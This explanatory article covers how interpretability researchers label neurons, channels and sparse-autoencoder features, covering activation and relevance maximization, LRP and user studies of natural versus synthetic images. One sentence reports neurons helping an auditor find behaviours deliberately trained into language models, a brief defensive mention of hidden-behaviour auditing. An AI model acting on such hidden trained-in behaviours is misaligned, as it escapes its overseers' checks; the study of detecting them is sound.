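# Labelling the concepts inside neural networks from reference examples

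## What is being labelled, and why examples are needed

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as the name of an object or the next word. Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic, but they don't write rules for telling a cat from a dog. Networks learn to do that from millions or billions of examples, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains. Interpretability is the field that studies what a given network has learned. One of its oldest methods is to take a single internal part of a network, find the inputs that activate it most strongly, and name what those inputs have in common.

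### From an input to layers of activations

A network works in layers. The input arrives as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel in three colours), and each layer computes a new list from the one before it. Every number in such a list is an activation, and the component that outputs it is a neuron. To get its activation, neuron *j* multiplies each incoming activation $a_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

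$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}, \qquad a_j = \sigma(z_j)$$

In many networks, σ replaces negative sums with zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 outputs 5 when its inputs are 3 and 1. When its inputs are 0 and 4, the sum is −4, so it outputs 0.

Language models follow the same scheme, with some additions. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate list of activations for each token. Some layers carry information between tokens. Others, called MLP blocks, work on one token at a time. The "neurons" of a language model are the numbers in the middle of these blocks.

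Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them all together to reduce the network's errors. This procedure doesn't require a neuron to have a role that a person could name, and it doesn't record the role if there is one. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, contrast this with an aeroplane, whose engineers add wings and wheels one at a time and know what each is for. Anthropic points out in *decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly but still do not know why it leads to the behaviour they see.

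A neuron deep inside an image classifier may have several thousand incoming weights, each attached to another neuron that also lacks a description. Hardly anyone could tell from these weights that the neuron responds to fur, so examples are needed. People can recognise the concept at a glance from a dozen photographs of furry animals that activate the neuron.

### Four kinds of unit

A "unit" here is any internal component that gets a label. The simplest unit is a single neuron. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) describes a language-model neuron that activates for the *Titanic* and, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines.

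Image networks mostly work with channels, also called filters. Each channel applies the same set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations. Researchers usually reduce this grid to one number per image by taking its maximum or sum. In one well-documented case, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the label "fur" to channel 274 in layer "features.28" of VGG-16, an image classifier.

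A direction is a weighted mixture of neurons. If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations for one input are a point $a$ in a space with 500 axes. The activation of a direction $v$ is the dot product $v \cdot a$, which measures how far the point lies along $v$. A neuron is the special case in which only one axis has nonzero weight. A standard example of a direction is the first principal component, along which a layer's activations vary most over a set of inputs. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the most important principal components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and that people in a user study found the components easier to interpret.

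The remaining kind is the feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations using a few active features from a very large set. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, from Anthropic's 2024 work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* summarizes that work.

### Unit, concept and label

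It helps to distinguish the unit, the concept and the label. The unit is a location in the network, which is not in dispute. The concept is the property of inputs that researchers think the unit responds to, so it is a hypothesis. The label is the wording someone gives to that hypothesis.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows that all three can differ in a single neuron, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in unrelated prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated system had labelled the neuron from the text that activates it, but the label does not mention John, so someone who searched the database of labels for "John" would miss it. The problem is partly the label's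 wording and partly the idea that a concept is a property of inputs, since the two kinds of prompt are linked in this neuron by the word it promotes in the output.

### Polysemantic units and the case for SAEs

Judged by its inputs alone, the "John" neuron looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. A well-known polysemantic unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such units are hard to label accurately, because a label like "cat face" is correct for only some of the images that activate the unit.

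Since about 2022, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. The world contains far more concepts than a layer has neurons, but most concepts are absent from any one input, so a network can store them as overlapping directions with only a little interference. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition and polysemanticity are different claims. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, because a layer could give each concept its own non-overlapping direction without any of those directions lining up with a neuron.

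SAEs are an attempt to recover those directions. The SAE takes a layer's activations *x*, computes a much longer list of feature activations $f_i$, and rebuilds *x* from them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and *b* is a constant. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes having many features active at once, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features this way and found many of them interpretable. An SAE's features are numbered but not named, so they still have to be labelled, in place of the neurons.

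Researchers now dispute whether neurons ever needed replacing. Evidence from 2023 suggested that few neurons were interpretable. Bricken and colleagues' median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now thinks much of the field, himself included, misread the early cases. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain obscure.

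Other results from 2026 are consistent with this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though it can still contribute different things on different occasions.

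The reception has been mixed. In *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the thesis, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Cammarata grants that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by his colleagues, accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

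*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So even if every neuron had one clean meaning, following a single prediction would require more labels as models grow.

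This argument matters less for labelling than one might expect. Dreyer and colleagues work with neurons and note that one can collect examples for SAE features in the same way. With either, it is sensible to allow for a unit that needs two labels.

### The task, step by step

The work has six parts.

1. Run a probing dataset through the network. This is the collection of inputs to search: the training images, say, or a large body of text. Record each unit's activation on each input.
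2. Choose reference examples for each unit. Usually these are the inputs with the highest activations. Some researchers choose by relevance instead, meaning the share of a particular output that an attribution method assigns to the unit.
3. Locate the concept within each example. A photograph of a dog on a lawn also contains grass and sky, and a heatmap can mark the part that matters to the unit.
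4. Name what the marked parts have in common. A person can do this, and so can a model.
5. Decide which units deserve the effort. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 MLP neurons. At one minute each, a person would need nearly four working years. In practice this decision often comes before any naming.
6. Test the label. A faithful label correctly predicts when the unit activates, including on inputs that played no part in choosing the name.

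The "fur" channel illustrates these steps. Achtibat and colleagues ran a set of held-out images through VGG-16 and kept the twelve in which channel 274 mattered most to the output "dog". They used a heatmap specific to that channel to crop each photograph to the region responsible, which left twelve patches of animal coat. "Fur" is an easy name to choose, but it is still a judgement. The researchers write that similar labels they gave to channels in a bird classifier rest on their "subjective understanding" of the examples. In one dog photograph, "fur" contributed more to the prediction than a second channel, "eye", which is some evidence that the channel was worth naming. Testing the label would require new images, some with fur and some with things that resemble it, such as a shaggy rug or dry grass. If the rug activates the channel as strongly as the dog does, "fur" is too narrow, and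 something like "fine strands" may be better.

### What the labels are for

One use of labelling is to catch a network that relies on an accidental cue. Achtibat and colleagues studied how a version of VGG-16 recognizes safes. For one photograph, a heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Several channels responded to it, including filter 361, whose examples showed thin white lettering. They then searched for other classes in which filter 361 matters and found similar watermarks on images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. When they switched off the 20 filters most involved, the network could still recognize the safe, so the watermark had helped but wasn't decisive. Filter 361 also responds to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so labelling it "watermark" and deleting it would damage the network's ability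 to recognize pumas.

Labels also let someone audit a whole model. Dreyer and colleagues built SemanticLens, which sorts a network's units by whether an expert would accept their concepts, and applied it to diagnosing melanoma from skin images. With language models, the worry is more often hidden behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. The neurons were chosen by the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and their effect on the output. Neurons chosen this way also generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

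Labelled channels also help explain single predictions. An ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, highlights the bird's head but does not show whether colour or shape mattered there. Using labelled channels, Achtibat and colleagues broke the prediction down into "red spot" and "black eyes" at the head and "dots" on the torso, and found that the dotted texture contributed most.

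### Starting from a concept instead

All of these methods start with a unit and then find a concept that describes it. In a second family of methods, the researcher chooses a concept first and looks for it in the network.

The simplest method is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict whether the input contains the concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to *k* neurons and varied *k* to see whether language models keep a concept in one neuron or spread it over many. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the layer, but not whether the network uses it. TCAV also looks for a direction matching a user-defined concept, and then measures whether the concept affects the output.

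Network Dissection, from 2017, falls somewhere in between. The Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes how it labels a channel. The method takes the image regions where the channel's activation is in its top 1%, and uses a separate segmentation model to mark where each concept on a fixed list appears. It scores each concept by intersection over union, which is the area the two sets of regions share divided by the total area they cover, and gives the channel the highest-scoring concept.

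These methods test whether a network represents a chosen concept. If a hospital wants to know whether its skin classifier has a representation of ruler marks, a probe is the direct way to find out, and no one has to search through thousands of units for one that responds to rulers. But every concept needs its own labelled data. Dreyer and colleagues also object that both probes and TCAV leave unexamined any part of the model that the expected concepts do not cover. The watermarks, for example, are sometimes hard to see with the naked eye, as Achtibat and colleagues remark, and it is difficult to imagine anyone listing faint white lettering as a concept for "mop". Reference examples revealed the lettering without anyone having thought of it beforehand.

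They can only do so for what the probing dataset contains. Without watermarked images in that dataset, filter 361 might have been mistaken for a detector of whiskers and webs.

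## Examples chosen by how strongly they activate a unit

The usual way to choose reference examples is activation maximization, a search for the inputs that give a unit its highest activation:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} T(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is a score for how strongly the input $x$ activates the unit, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs to search. The formula covers two methods. If $\mathcal{X}$ contains every possible image, the researcher has to generate $x^{*}$ by optimization. If $\mathcal{X}$ is a probing dataset, the researcher can run the whole dataset through the network and pick the input with the highest score.

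### Generating an input or selecting one

To generate an image, a program starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the score, which is the effect that a slight increase in each pixel's brightness would have on it. The program then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this thousands of times:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x T(x)$$

The constant η sets the size of each step. Researchers call the result a synthetic image or a feature visualization.

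In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues trace this method to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal. The basic method produces noisy pictures, so later researchers added constraints, such as rotating the image at random during the optimization or favouring natural-looking structure. A 2017 article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert popularized a refined version. The constraints make the pictures easier to read, but some of what a viewer sees then comes from the researchers' choices and not from the unit.

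The argument for generating images is that concepts rarely appear alone in photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, and a viewer couldn't tell from them whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky. A synthetic image should contain only what raises the unit's activation.

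Selecting examples takes much less computing time, however, because a single pass through a dataset gives the activations of all the units. In the same study, generating one batch of synthetic images for one unit took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card. Even at two minutes each, the roughly seven thousand units of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) would take nearly ten days on that card.

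Generating examples is even harder for text, because words can't be adjusted gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe selection as a prominent approach for SAE features, with a second language model summarizing the top passages. They object that researchers must search a large body of text again for every new SAE, and that the summary describes what the passages share, which may not be what the feature represents. They instead trained a model to produce a label from the feature's direction alone. But its training labels came from top-activating passages, so this method still depends on activation maximization.

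### From a grid of activations to a ranked list

Selection has three steps: give every input a score, sort the inputs by score, and keep the top *k*. Scoring a channel involves a real choice between the sum and the maximum of its grid of activations. With $z_i(x)$ for the activation at position *i*, Achtibat and colleagues define the sum score and the maximum score as follows:

$$T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x), \qquad T_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i z_i(x)$$

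The sum favours images that show the concept in many places, and the maximum favours images with one strong response. Suppose a channel responds to woven textures and outputs a 4 × 4 grid. The probing dataset has three images. In the first, a tablecloth with a faint weave fills the frame. The other two each show a single wicker basket, one against a plain wall and the other on gravel. Gravel pushes this channel's activation below zero.

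| Image | Activations | Sum | Sum with negatives set to zero | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablecloth | 1 at all 16 positions | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Basket against a wall | 9 at one position, 0 at the other 15 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Basket on gravel | 12 at one position, −1 at the other 15 | −3 | 12 | 12 |

The sum and the maximum rank these images in opposite orders. With *k* = 1, the sum keeps the tablecloth and the maximum keeps the basket on gravel, so an annotator might label the same channel "cloth" or "basket" depending on which measure was used.

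Achtibat and colleagues point out that, in a sum, regions with negative activations can cancel a strong response elsewhere in the image, unless the researcher sets negative activations to zero first. The basket on gravel also illustrates this problem. Taking the maximum avoids it, but the images it selects can be harder to interpret, since only a small part of each one may show the concept.

Many studies use the mean activation over all positions. If every image has the same size, the mean is the sum divided by a constant, so both give the same ranking. For text passages of different lengths, the two rankings can differ.

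Sorting puts the inputs in order, so that $T(x_1) \ge T(x_2) \ge \dots \ge T(x_n)$, and the reference examples are the first *k*:

$$\mathcal{X}_k = \{x_1, \dots, x_k\}$$

Some studies show the inputs that activate a unit least alongside those that activate it most. When inputs are scored by relevance instead of activation, the procedure is called relevance maximization.

### Natural against synthetic examples

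By 2020, researchers had used synthetic images for a decade without measuring whether the images help people predict what a unit inside a network will do. Borowski and colleagues designed a two-choice task to measure this. Participants saw images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 on one side of a screen, images that activate it least on the other side, and two new photographs in the middle. They had to pick the photograph that also activates the channel strongly, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and then learned whether they were right.

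The first experiment tested ten people familiar with image networks on 45 channels, with nine images shown on each side. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with natural reference images and 82% with synthetic ones. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with natural images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. The advantage of natural images surprised the researchers, who had included them only as a baseline.

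The second experiment tested ten experts and thirteen lay people on 80 channels, varying the number and type of images they saw. With a single strongly activating image, participants were right 73% of the time if it was natural and about 65% if it was synthetic. Accuracy tended to improve when they saw nine images instead of one, and when they also saw minimally activating images, with larger gains for natural images. With nine strongly and nine minimally activating images, accuracy was 91% for natural images and 72% for synthetic ones. The same arrangement had given 92% and 82% in the first experiment, so it is more certain that natural images helped more than how much more they helped.

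Experts did no better than lay people, to whom the researchers had explained the task as guessing a computer program's "favorite images". Results were also similar whether the channels were randomly sampled or hand-picked for being easy to interpret. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to hire annotators without a technical background to match images, but naming a concept is a different task.

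One could object that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the test images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural inputs, and that defenders of synthetic images had claimed these capture a unit's preferences more precisely. If they do, that precision should have helped here.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers deliberately chose extreme test images to get the best possible performance. They ranked 50,000 photographs for each channel, and always took the correct answer from between the 91st and 110th places and the wrong answer from the bottom 20. So 92% is the accuracy for telling the top 0.2% from the very bottom, and is little evidence of accuracy on the photographs in between.

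### What the follow-up studies changed

If synthetic images isolate the cause of an activation, they should be most useful for predicting how the activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers and two experts in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square patch in each. One copy had the patch where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

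People were right about 68% of the time with synthetic reference images, 66–67% with natural ones or a mixture, and 60% with no references. Blurring everything in the natural images except the most important patch did not noticeably help. The claimed advantage of synthetic images therefore did not appear, even in the task best suited to showing it. Natural images had no advantage either, and neither kind added much to what people could guess from the photograph itself.

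The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether larger and newer networks are easier to interpret. It repeated Borowski and colleagues' two-choice task on 767 units from nine image models, which ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Accuracy with natural images was around 80% for every model, and no model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Natural images beat synthetic ones in every model tested with both. (The researchers left out synthetic images for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, because they knew of no sound way to generate them.)

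The most important result came from a harder version of the task, run on two of the models. The researchers kept the same top reference images but took the test images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Such images still activate the unit more than 99 out of 100 images do, but accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not reliably easy in this one. Evidently, people can learn to recognize the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning how it responds to images that activate it slightly less, so the labels they write may describe only the strongest ones.

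All these experiments are expensive. Testing every unit of InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a test image *q* and a set of reference images *E*. The strongly activating test image $q^+$ should resemble the top references $E^+$ more than the bottom references $E^-$, and for the weakly activating image $q^-$ it should be the other way round. The difference

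$$\Delta = \big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)\big]$$

measures how clearly this holds, and the predicted probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha \Delta}}$$

where α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. Averaging *p* over 20 trials gives a unit's score. These scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual units. Since the human results are themselves noisy, the best possible correlation was about 0.82. The researchers then used the method to pick out units that it predicted would be especially easy or hard, and new participants did find them easy or hard.

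The researchers used this tool to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. InceptionV1 again scored highest, and models that classify images more accurately tended to score lower. The models differed mostly in their units with very low scores, while their best units scored about equally well. An exploratory comparison of a layer's own units with SAE features showed no systematic difference. The researchers also followed one network through training. Its average score peaked after the first pass through the training data and then declined, perhaps because the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

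That network scored above chance even before training, apparently because its units responded strongly to colour. A good score therefore shows that a unit's top images look alike, which helps with labelling but doesn't mean the unit has learned anything.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the two-choice task. Participants can do better than chance without useful top reference images, by ruling out the test photograph that resembles the minimally activating images. The study repeated the task for two of the nine models, replacing the top reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, compared with 50% for guessing. In the 2023 results, participants had scored 83%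 for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines from these scores puts the transformer ahead, by 27 points to 23.

This makes it harder to interpret the benefit that earlier work found from adding bottom images, because some of the gain may come from eliminating the wrong answer rather than from understanding the concept better. Small differences between models now look unreliable too. But it doesn't explain the advantage of natural images, which also appeared when Borowski and colleagues showed a single top image and no bottom ones.

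Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with a single new photograph, and asked participants to click where they thought the unit responded. They tested SAE features from six vision transformers. On a scale where chance is 50, scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, to 86 for a transformer that learned from labelled photographs. When other participants described the features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a unit. Participants always saw one synthetic image, nine natural images and their heatmaps together, so we can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

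Natural examples are therefore the sensible default for image models. Synthetic images are weak evidence on their own, but they are worth adding when the natural ones all share several properties, as with the feathers and the sky.

### Practical choices

Borowski and colleagues chose nine reference images after people in pilot tests preferred nine to four. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) used the 48 highest and 48 lowest images for each channel in a matching task. Each set was split into two groups of 24, and participants matched whole groups with one another. More examples show more of the variety within a concept, but the right number also depends on the size of the dataset. The top nine of 50,000 images are the top 0.018%. The matching task drew on a million images, so its top 48 were a more extreme selection, the top 0.005%. Using the same number of examples from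 a larger dataset will show a narrower range of the unit's behaviour.

Sorting inputs by activation does not remove duplicates. If a dataset contains the same press photograph six times, or the same software licence on hundreds of web pages, the copies get nearly equal activations and appear together in the ranking, though they are hardly more informative than a single copy. A simple remedy is to go down the sorted list and skip any input that closely resembles one already on the shortlist. The number of skipped inputs is worth recording, because near-duplicates sometimes show what the unit responds to. If it responds to a particular logo or a famous quotation, near-duplicates will be at the top because they all contain that logo or quotation.

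Some studies search the training data for examples, and others search held-out data. Borowski and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images, which the network had not seen in training. The 2021 study searched about half of the training images, and the 2023 study also drew on the training set. Training data is usually more plentiful and contains incidental features that the network may have learned, such as watermarks. But a network can respond unusually strongly to inputs it has partly memorized, so a concept that looks clear in the training data may be less clear elsewhere. The training data seems the better place to start for finding out what a network has learned.

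An SAE feature in a language model has a separate activation for every token, but an annotator needs to see a passage, so each passage needs a single score. The common solution is to score a passage by its strongest token and show the text around that token. This is the maximum score again, with tokens in place of image positions, and it suits a feature that fires on single words. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on the word "whereas" in one passage and 0 on the other words, while in a second passage it has an activation of 1 on each of 40 tokens. The maximum ranks the first passage higher (8 against 1), and the sum ranks the second higher (40 against 8). For a broad concept such as "legal text", the second passage might be the better example. A sum also tends to be larger for longer passages, so the mean is safer if passages differ in length.

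The ranking should include each passage only once. Otherwise, a text that repeats a word ten times can take up ten places. When a feature fires on one common word, thousands of passages may have almost the same activation. Tiny differences then determine the top twenty, and an annotator could mistake a chance similarity among those passages for part of the concept. A random sample of the nearly tied passages would be more representative.

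Some features are too rare or too common for a list of top examples to be informative. If a feature fires in only three passages of the dataset, a list of twenty will include seventeen where it doesn't fire. *ScopeSAE* (2026) filters features by an activation threshold and by the number of contexts, then has the language model GPT-4o judge a random sample of the remaining features from their top-activating contexts. Colin and colleagues excluded features that were too common, meaning active on more than 10% of image patches. The features left after such filtering look more interpretable on average than the whole set, so papers should report how many features were removed alongside any score.

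## Examples chosen by their effect on the output

A high activation shows that an input drives a unit strongly, but not that the unit influences the output. The next layer may multiply the activation by a weight close to zero, or other units may cancel it. An annotator who names such a unit from its top-activating inputs is describing cases in which the unit has little effect on the output.

The images that most strongly activate channel 350 in layer "features.26" of VGG-16 show brightly coloured cars, along with some bananas and artichokes. Achtibat and colleagues found that for the top image, an ambulance, the channel ranked only 27th in its layer by contribution to the network's output, with 0.8% of the total. For a photograph of an alligator, it ranked second, with 5.1%. The three classes it contributes to most are alligator, limousine and crocodile. So the channel matters for reptile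 scales as well as for cars, and bright colour seems largely irrelevant.

The researchers concluded that examples should show what a unit is used for. In 2022 they proposed choosing examples by relevance, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023.

### Dividing an output among the units

They measure relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. After the network processes an input as usual, the researcher picks one output, such as the score for "dog". That output gets a relevance equal to its score, and all other outputs get zero. Two rules carry the relevance back through the layers.

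Under the first rule, neuron *j* splits its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. Input *i* contributed $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to the neuron's sum $z_j$, so it receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

A unit usually feeds many neurons, so the second rule adds up what it receives from all of them:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

If a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 1, the inputs contribute 6 and −1, which add up to 5. If the neuron's relevance is 5, the first input receives 6 and the second receives −1. Negative relevance means that an input lowered the output. A neuron with an activation of 0 contributes nothing to the next layer, so it receives no relevance and passes none on.

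Splitting relevance in proportion neither creates nor destroys any:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j \, \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j} = \sum_j R_j$$

The relevances in each layer add up to the score that the researcher started with. This conservation property is why it makes sense to speak of a unit's share of that score. It holds exactly only if $z_j$ contains only the contributions. Many neurons also add a constant, the bias, which absorbs some of the relevance.

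In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) describe relevance as an amount carried by each path that runs from the input to the output through one neuron in each layer. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevance of all paths through it.

### Ranking inputs by relevance

Relevance maximization keeps the procedure of activation maximization, but replaces the activation at each position *i* of a channel with the relevance at that position:

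$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta), \qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the conditions of the calculation, above all the output being explained.

Suppose a unit feeds directly into two outputs, "safe" with a weight of 2 and "puma" with a weight of 0.1. A photograph of a puma activates the unit at 9, and a photograph of a safe activates it at 5. With only one layer between the unit and the outputs, the unit's relevance to each output is its activation times that output's weight.

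| Image | Activation | Relevance to the image's own class | Relevance to "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puma | 9 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Safe | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The puma activates this unit most strongly, but the safe comes first by a wide margin when images are ranked by the unit's relevance to their own class, because the network barely uses the unit to recognize pumas.

The last column gives the relevance of both images to the same output, "safe", and the puma ranks first again. For a fixed class, a single linear layer multiplies every activation by the same weight, so the two rankings agree if that weight is positive. They can differ mainly when the images belong to different classes or when there are more layers between the activation and the output.

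To see the effect of further layers, suppose units $x_1$ and $x_2$ feed a neuron that outputs $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and this neuron alone determines the class score. In one image, $x_1$ is 9 and $x_2$ is 10, so the neuron outputs 0 and $x_1$ has no relevance. In another image of the same class, $x_1$ is 4 and $x_2$ is 1, so the neuron outputs 3 and $x_1$ has a relevance of 4. The second image therefore ranks above the first by the relevance of $x_1$, even though $x_1$ is more active in the first.

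This example also shows that relevance divides up a score and does not predict what would happen without the unit. Switching off $x_1$ in the second image would lower the score by 3, from 3 to 0, although the unit's relevance was 4.

Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between activation and relevance for one strongly activating neuron in a layer of a ResNet, another type of image classifier. Activation is therefore informative about relevance but a poor substitute for it.

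Relevance maximization also favours images that the network classifies confidently, because the relevance to be divided starts at the output score. This helps to show a unit's normal use, but it pushes doubtful cases down the list. It also causes trouble when researchers add images from another dataset, which tend to get low scores. The remedy is to divide each relevance by the sum of the absolute relevances in its layer:

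$$R^{\text{norm}}_i = \frac{R_i}{\sum_k |R_k|}$$

Achtibat and colleagues used extra images to label channels in a bird classifier. With bird photographs alone, the examples often showed whole birds of one species, which have many properties in common. Adding images from ImageNet made the concepts "red spot" and "dots" easier to recognize.

The method needs a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one. Collecting examples for all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 from 50,000 images took 27 minutes on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, so running time is hardly a problem for a network of this size.

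### A different set for each class

A unit's relevance, unlike its activation, depends on which output a researcher wants to explain. The same unit can therefore have one set of examples for "hen" and another for "ambulance".

Examples chosen by their effect on the output help to label channel 457 in layer "features.28" of VGG-16. The channel's overall list of examples mixes many kinds of object, though most have some red in them. Achtibat and colleagues averaged the channel's relevance over each class, found that it mattered most for "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", and made a separate list for each. These lists showed red berries, red stripes and the red growths on a hen's head, which makes "red" a much safer label. For channel 209, the top classes were "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled wading bird) and "chain mail", which share a regular pattern of dots.

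Separate lists also help with a polysemantic unit, since a single list of eight images may show only one of its concepts. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) adopts class-specific sets for this kind of work, with a human expert choosing the label. However, its experiments used the sets only to check concepts, so they don't show whether the sets help experts choose better labels.

Researchers can partly identify what a unit contributes to the "hen" output by finding which images labelled "hen" activate it most. But a photograph of a hen may also contain a fence and a bucket, and the unit might be responding to those. Selecting images by the unit's relevance to the "hen" output excludes responses that don't support that output. This method also doesn't require labelled images, because the researcher can start from any of the network's outputs.

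A researcher who looks only at the top of the sorted list misses the cases in which a unit counts against a class, which are at the bottom. In a network that Achtibat and colleagues trained to classify faces as male or female, two channels for shirt collars had negative relevance to "female". Negative relevance can also separate units that look alike by activation, such as filters that all respond to buttons, some of which count for "remote control" and others against it.

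### The watermarked safe

The watermarked photograph of a safe shows how much the choice of examples can matter. Achtibat and colleagues looked for the filters involved by adding up the relevance of each filter in layer "features.30" within the band that contained the watermark. Filters 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 stood out.

The images that activated these filters most had roughly "white strokes" in common, and nothing in them suggested a watermark. For filter 361, they included spiders' webs and whiskers. The images with the highest relevance mostly showed written characters instead.

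Both labels are at least partly right, since thin white lettering consists of white strokes. "White strokes" is probably more faithful, because it also predicts the filter's response to a web. "Written characters" describes what the network mainly uses the filter for. Someone checking the model for accidental cues needs to know about that use, and would have had little reason to suspect it from the label "white strokes".

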